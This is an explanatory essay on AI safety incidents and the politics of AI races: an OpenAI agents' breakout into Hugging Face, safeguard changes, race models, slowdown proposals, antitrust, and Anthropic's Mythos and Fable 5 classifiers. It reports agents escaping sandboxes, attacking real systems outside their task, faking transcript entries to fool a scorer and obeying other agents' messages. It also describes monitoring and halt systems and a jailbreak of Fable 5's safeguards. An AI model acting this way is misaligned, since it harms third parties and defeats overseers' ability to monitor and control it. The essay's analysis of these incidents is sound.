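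OpenAI was already monitoring agents' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's coding agents. It says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also reports that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during the same test.

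OpenAI obtained these results itself, after it knew what to look for. METR's investigation did not examine whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that it had disclosed any removal important to its conclusions. If OpenAI's results are right, the company knew how to build a safeguard that would have caught the attack but had not applied it to a test in which it asked highly capable agents to hack software.

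OpenAI had learned from the flattery episode to take its staff's early doubts more seriously. But the 2025 reforms concerned product releases, and the company still missed this similar fault, which arose in research.

Future faults may also be harder to recognise. The agents found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. All were small trials that were easy to notice. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But the same technique could mislead a human investigator, and more capable agents might use it better.

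### The old exchange, about a real event

LeCun told Fortune's Emily Forlini that the agents in the break-in were doing exactly what people had asked them to do, and that the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, October 1, 2026). *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) adds that he considered such incidents completely preventable and thought several AI companies did not understand cybersecurity well enough.

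Dario Amodei, who has called for a slower pace of development, argues that people must not dismiss the break-in as a one-off. The headline of Constantin's (2026) report on the interview quotes LeCun's opinion of Amodei: *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

This repeats the 2019 exchange, with a real event in place of the coffee robot. LeCun had asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build a car without brakes. By his own account, OpenAI, one of the world's leading developers, had now fitted very bad ones. Amodei and LeCun therefore agree that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards, so it is hard to argue that competent developers always have them. They disagree about whether better engineering will prevent something worse.

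LeCun's claim that the agents did what people asked is only partly right. OpenAI had asked them to attack the software in their tasks, and some of them noted that Hugging Face was outside that assignment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, was more careful when he told Fortune (2026) in July that the agents had pursued the goal they were given in the cleverest way they could think of, which nobody had expected. That is close to Russell's complaint about fixed objectives, since even if the agents were following orders, those orders left out something important.

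Safety advocates consider the agents' behaviour more worrying than the leaks. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Mowshowitz argues that an AI system fails the test when it tries to attack what it should know is a real target, whether or not it succeeds. On this view, a perfect sandbox would have prevented the harm without fixing the fault. OpenAI partly agrees. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, it concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

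The evidence supports LeCun's view that OpenAI could have prevented the break-in. A year before it, James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, and his research group had published work on making sandboxes harder to escape. But in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he recalled that some people had told researchers like him that they were guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality". People who know how to build a safeguard can still leave it out because they think the danger is imaginary.

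Evidence also supports Amodei's warning. OpenAI's technical report calls the break-in the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Similar failures are not rare, though that exact combination may well be. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Harvard Gazette mentions agents that created false identities to gain access to real people and companies during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. METR had documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

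Anthropic's incidents show that a fault can appear without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz writes that a miscommunication had left Anthropic's test environment open to the internet, and that its models got into the systems of real companies. In one case, the model realised that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic discovered all this only when it checked its records after OpenAI's announcement.

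Some people accept LeCun's diagnosis but not his conclusion that there is no reason for alarm. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, considers the models pattern-matching machines that do not understand what they are doing. Yet in *Three reactions to Anthropics’s latest apologia*, he saw the incidents as evidence that the leading companies were "in over their heads". Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management and not its agents. Bessent concluded that companies must answer for such failures. California has since sued OpenAI over this failure.

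How much harm the next failure does will depend partly on how quickly AI improves. At an event in Seoul on October 12, LeCun said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take control. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026) also reports his claim that AI development, with proper safety standards, is safer than building jets. If progress is gradual enough, each failure should be only a little worse than the last, and people will have time to learn from it.

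Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is less confident. Writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, she called the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". There is some reason to take this seriously, because the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. They would have much less evidence if later agents left their plans out of that reasoning, as Google's model more often left out its shortcuts.

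### What OpenAI changed

By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the research model behind most of the attack. On August 18, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold after that.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the decision to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The framework is a published statement of which dangers OpenAI tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In it, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at the Critical level. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns, and that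 it denied reacting "to Hugging Face specifically".

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. In June, before this rule was in place, the on-call staff let a suspicious run continue.

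OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, such as the "GO" message. Changing the agents' behaviour addresses the cause more directly than repairing the sandbox does, though OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

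The improved defences soon failed in at least one respect. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It had not done this after the warnings in May and June.

During that pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter standard of evidence. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that AI is harder to analyse as rigorously,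 because models develop complex new behaviour at each level of ability.

By November, OpenAI had cut frontier training off from the live internet. It now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, so staff can find weaknesses first. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before release.

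These measures make it more likely that OpenAI will notice a fault and limit the damage. They depend partly on models continuing to write down what they intend to do, which the company now tests for during training and before release. It is less certain that OpenAI has corrected the agents' behaviour. The company says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it relies heavily on isolating and monitoring the models.

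## What competition does to spending on safety

Safeguards take up computing power and time that a developer could use to get ahead. OpenAI's extended monitoring, for example, requires extra computing power that a rival without such monitoring doesn't need. Safety advocates fear a race in which being first is worth so much that developers are tempted to give up safety for speed. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races to find out when developers would give in.

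### A race between teams that can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

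A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds a rival winning. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams face the same choice, so the model looks for a safety level that no team would want to change if all the others had chosen it too. At that level, each team wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

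1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Each extra win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, because a rival's AI would also have succeeded with probability s. The team therefore gains εse/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs the team ε/n.

The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost. That gives se/μ = 1/n, or

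s = μ/(ne),

with s capped at 1. If μ is 1, the results are:

| Teams | e | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

LeCun had asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. In this model, every team knows the danger and how to remove it, yet with e at 1, two teams leave a 50 percent chance of disaster. If both chose complete safety, each could expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25, but either team could then gain by cutting its precautions slightly.

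The result depends heavily on e, which measures how bad a team considers losing relative to a disaster. Few executives would say that losing to a competitor is at least as bad as human extinction, and if they consider it only half as bad, two teams take every precaution. With more teams, a milder rivalry is enough to make them less careful, and twenty teams would all choose complete safety only if e were 0.05 or less.

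When μ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. If μ doubles to 2, two teams choose complete safety even when e is 1.

### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
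|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions if it is weak, to make up for the weakness. When the teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a team with a lead of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.9, and one with a lead of 0.1 chooses 0.1.

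Extra teams usually add to the danger, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The finding about information does not hold in general. In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let a weaker competitor win by chance. In their model, rivals who learn that they are far apart in capability compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut their precautions drastically. Unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, the first effect is stronger, and the race is safer when everyone's capability is public than when each side knows only its own.

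Emery-Xu and his colleagues mention a case in which ignorance of a rival's progress drove a race. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

### Races in which rivals can respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, but real developers can watch one another and change course, which gives them a chance to stop together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

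If each firm sees immediately when the other stops racing, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster. They also race to disaster if each trusts too little that the other is rational enough to stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate, it can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

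Sceptics can argue that rivals have good reason to hold back because a disaster would harm them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, models firms that can slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances steadily. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but an outcome in which the leader pauses to let safety catch up is stable. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen.

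*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a simpler game with the same three zones. A player who cuts corners against a safe rival expects 121.6 points if no disaster follows, compared with 59 if both play safe. Cutting corners against a safe rival therefore gives the higher expected score unless the risk of disaster is above about 51 percent. Between 51 and 92 percent, each player does best by copying the other. Above 92 percent, playing safe is the only stable choice.

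Fear of a shared disaster can therefore restrain a race, but only among companies that believe the danger is large. An executive who agrees with LeCun that extinction is nothing to worry about has no such reason to slow down. In some models, even fear is not enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), coming second is so bad that players race however large the catastrophe would be. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, companies race even though they expect to be worse off if they reach their goal.

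### More safety research or a slower race?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much competition matters. The model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, while reaching the end early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. Safety knowledge builds up and reduces the danger at every later stage.

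In the main version of the model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule limiting every lab's research would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 percent. If the labs kept racing but devoted 25 percent of their computing to safety research instead of 5 percent, the chance would fall only to about 54 percent, because they would still have so little time to learn.

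The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition to make the labs race at the assumed speed. These numbers are therefore not forecasts. The benefit of delay also depends on safety knowledge growing with time. If researchers learned nothing useful, a slower race could expose people to dangerous systems for longer.

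Gan finds that a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. If all labs published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. This gives some support to LeCun's preference for openness. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

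### One careless developer among many

In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions matter. But any one of several developers may cause the harm, as in Carlsmith's example of 50 developers. Suppose each of 20 developers has an independent 5 percent chance of skipping a necessary safeguard. The chance that all 20 keep it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one skips it is about 64 percent. To reduce that to 5 percent, each developer's chance of skipping it would have to fall to about 0.26 percent.

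Competition can make this worse by making each developer more likely to skip the safeguard. If each developer's chance of skipping it rose from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of the 20 would do so would be about 88 percent.

Sceptics can reply that there are not 20 developers at the frontier. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto argues that two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate it. If each has a 5 percent chance of skipping a safeguard, the chance that at least one does is just under 10 percent. That is reassuring only while nobody else can build something equally dangerous. Each company also makes many decisions. One developer that releases 20 models, with a 5 percent chance of skipping a safeguard each time, has a 64 percent chance of skipping at least one, the same as for 20 developers that release one model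 each.

The calculation also treats the decisions as independent, although developers copy one another's methods and answer to some of the same regulators. And skipping a safeguard need not cause a disaster, because another safeguard may catch the fault.

### Why a competitor might still be careful

A company may spend more on safety if doing so brings in business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes this effect in its account of profit. It models companies that sell products based on another firm's language model. Their profit is their sales revenue minus production costs, access fees and safety-related costs. The safety-related costs depend on how much the product is used and how much the seller and the model's provider have each invested in safety. Such a company has a selfish reason to prevent harm that it would have to pay for.

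An AI company has less reason to prevent harm when it falls on people other than the company and its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. The report also warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition for staff can instead encourage responsible practices, an effect he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

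Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he has a stake in the conclusion. He also acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

A leader may be able to take more care than its rivals. The 2013 model supports this, but only when everyone knows who is ahead and the lead is large. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, adds that the effect of a lead depends on how hostile the rivals are. When they are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this work as showing that a larger gap makes a race safer when hostility is low but more dangerous when it is high. A desperate follower can take risks that offset the leader's caution.

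Competition can even slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. A cautious company can leave others to discover the faults, but the faults will go undiscovered if every company waits.

### When it pays to cooperate

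In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treat safety as a collective action problem. Each company may want everyone to be careful but refuse to be the only careful one. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust their rivals to do the same, value the outcome if everyone is careful, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating and expect to suffer if everyone is careless.

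An invented example shows how these conditions work together. Suppose two companies earn 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the other earns 8. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p expects to earn 10p by being careful and 8p + 4(1 − p) by being careless, so it expects to earn more from care only if p is above two thirds. If the law guaranteed a careful company at least 2 when its rival was careless, the threshold would fall to one half.

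"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" proposes joint research on safety, more outside oversight, rewards for companies that meet safety standards, and efforts to correct false beliefs about AI development. Inspections can help a company trust its rivals, and penalties can make cheating less profitable, even if executives become no more ethical.

In January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

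### Amodei's proposal to slow down

On September 12, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown in AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January he had considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Amodei's essay appeared within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had drawn public attention to the fears of people who build AI.

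Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also persuaded him that a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

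He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about preventing such behaviour. Current models do show these faults, and he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He did not propose to halt training. His plan had three steps:

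1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

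In the race models' terms, the evaluators would give rivals a reason to trust one another, and the limits would be Gan's common rule.

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because doing so would be unwise given safety concerns. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need.

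Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Musk nor Altman had endorsed the full plan. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." He had a commercial connection to Anthropic, which was a major customer for his data centres.

Both sides of the older dispute can cite this episode. The people in charge wanted more safeguards, as sceptics would expect, but they also indicated that competition made it hard to act alone, as advocates had warned. Acting alone was still possible, since OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September without waiting for its rivals.

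Some critics objected to who was making the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He did not want the industry to regulate itself. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position is most attractive to the leader, which gives it a selfish reason to propose one. But the leader also has the most to lose by slowing alone, so others may find its offer easier to accept.

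### The objection about China

President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins." ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains that the White House did not want the United States to lose its edge over China. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance.

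Trump's argument is strong if a slowdown binds only one side. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and agree to spend six more months on their next generation of models. They would still finish six months before Chinese companies that didn't slow down. If their lead were only three months, they would finish three months after them. How much a slowdown would set American companies back against their Chinese rivals therefore depends on the size of their lead and on whether China slows down too.

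Amodei shares part of the president's concern. He wants to keep the controls on exports to China, and he opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

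He expected some agreements with China to be easier than others. Both countries might ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. A speed limit would do the most to slow a race, but each country would need to see inside the other's laboratories to know whether the other was keeping to it.

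In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. As with companies, self-interest restrains governments only if they think the danger is serious. A president who believes that the winner takes everything and that the machine will obey has little reason to agree to a moratorium.

### The law against collusion

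American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, because rivals who agree to produce less can charge more. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could look very similar. Amodei therefore wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main agencies that enforce antitrust law, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies write the rules while protected by an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption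 a ruse.

Others thought the companies could cooperate without a waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any leading lab that had a concern.

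These reassurances cover only part of Amodei's plan. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 statement by the two agencies lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement does not necessarily allow rivals to agree on how fast they develop AI or when they release it. Companies can probably warn one another about a dangerous fault, but it is much less clear whether they may jointly slow down.

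According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) adds that the alleged agreement could have harmed paying subscribers. The case shows why a company might hesitate even to discuss a slowdown with its rivals.

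The companies nevertheless kept seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, approaching both Congress and federal regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The matter was still open on November 17, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

A law that set the same limits for everyone would make a private agreement unnecessary. Amodei considers this the most effective method because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him on this point and argues in reply that large companies can afford to comply with heavy regulation but new ones cannot. If so, a law might reduce the number of competitors. In most of the race models, fewer competitors means more safety, but antitrust law exists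 to prevent such a reduction.

### What the companies had agreed by December

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists what they promised:

- internal controls on what their models can do and how well they are aligned
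- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside evaluator
- a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting without signing.

The accord leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes. Gan concludes that the accord's audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. The companies had accepted something like the outside checks in Amodei's plan, but not its limits on the speed of development.

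The White House also took a small step towards cooperation with China during a state visit in September, when it moved to set up a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents to each other. They could use a hotline to share warnings, but not to learn how fast the other is developing AI.

In November, Amodei reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The American Conservative questioned how independent they would be, since Anthropic was paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Amodei also outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would limit how fast AI could improve itself and pace the development of the most advanced models, but these limits were still a proposal two months after his rivals had agreed with him.

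## What AI companies have done about safeguards so far

If sceptics are right, developers who can build a powerful AI system will also build its safeguards, and their conduct should show it. Researchers began checking before any such system existed. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to identify every project in the world that was working towards AGI, and found 45. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched more widely and found 72. They also sorted the projects in both surveys by what each had made public about safety:

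| Position on safety | 2017 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Active: makes dedicated efforts | 13 (29%) | 18 (25%) |
| Moderate: acknowledges the issue but makes no dedicated effort | 4 (9%) | 12 (17%) |
| Dismissive: argues that the concerns are mistaken | 2 (4%) | 4 (6%) |
| Unspecified: too little public information to tell | 26 (58%) | 38 (53%) |

Only a quarter of the projects in the 2020 survey reported dedicated work on safety. Two of the companies, Monad and Susaro, took much the same view as LeCun. They acknowledged that AGI might be risky but considered the risks implausible if people built it correctly.

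These figures are weaker evidence against the sceptics than they seem. A project may work on safety without publishing anything about it, as Fitzgerald and colleagues point out. The survey also counts a hobbyist's project the same as DeepMind, and 30 of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer. DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the four largest projects, were already working together on safety research. Sceptics expect developers to add safeguards when their systems become powerful enough to need them, and in 2020 hardly any systems were that powerful. By 2026, several companies had systems that could do serious damage, so their conduct is a fairer test of the sceptics' prediction.

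### Holding back Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic said it had decided against a general release because of this large increase in capabilities. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that Mythos might be used in cyberattacks if software makers could not test their defences against it first.

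Anthropic gave software defenders a head start by giving them access to its Mythos model. Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Microsoft, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

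This fits the sceptics' prediction well. A leading developer recognised a danger during its own testing and held back a product it could have sold, before the product had caused a disaster.

### What the safeguards on Fable 5 cost

Two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners, and offered Claude Fable 5, which has many more, to everyone. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, told Fortune (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026) that greater confidence in these safeguards was the reason for the timing.

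The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what a user asks and what the model writes. If a classifier detects dangerous work in biology or hacking, it blocks Fable 5 from answering, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin.

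An invented example shows how such a margin can frustrate ordinary users. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will block 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 20,000 harmless ones, or about 200 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the company knew the safeguards would frustrate legitimate biologists but went ahead with them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In the month before the launch, Anthropic also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its defences against hacking.

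Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. On June 12, after learning of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

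Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Fable 5. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

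Sceptics can point out that the repair took less than three weeks. Advocates can answer that a government order forced the suspension, and that Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards. Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks and relied on several layers of defence to make serious ones rare.

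### Is the restraint marketing?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also tells customers how powerful the product is. LeCun's charge that Amodei hypes the dangers of AI applies easily to Mythos, particularly since some of the world's richest companies were among the first to receive it. Once their free credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (roughly, word fragments) they send to the model and $125 per million it writes.

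Some outsiders thought the caution was justified. The software developer Simon Willison titled his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies, calls Mythos's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws unprecedented. It reports that the model wrote working exploits without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. If that is right, the danger Anthropic described was real, whether or not the company also benefited from the publicity.

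Marketing also explains the announcements better than it explains the classifiers, because a company can advertise a dangerous model without refusing to answer harmless questions from paying biologists. But Anthropic has not published how many sales it lost, so nobody outside the company can say how much it sacrificed.

One of Fable 5's safeguards serves Anthropic's commercial interests more directly. Willison pointed to a passage in which Anthropic says it also limits the model's usefulness for developing competing models. Unlike the safeguards for biology and hacking, this one is invisible to users, who may get worse help from Fable 5 instead of an answer from another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and argued that it would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its rules. The safeguard also protects Anthropic's lead, and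 outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more.

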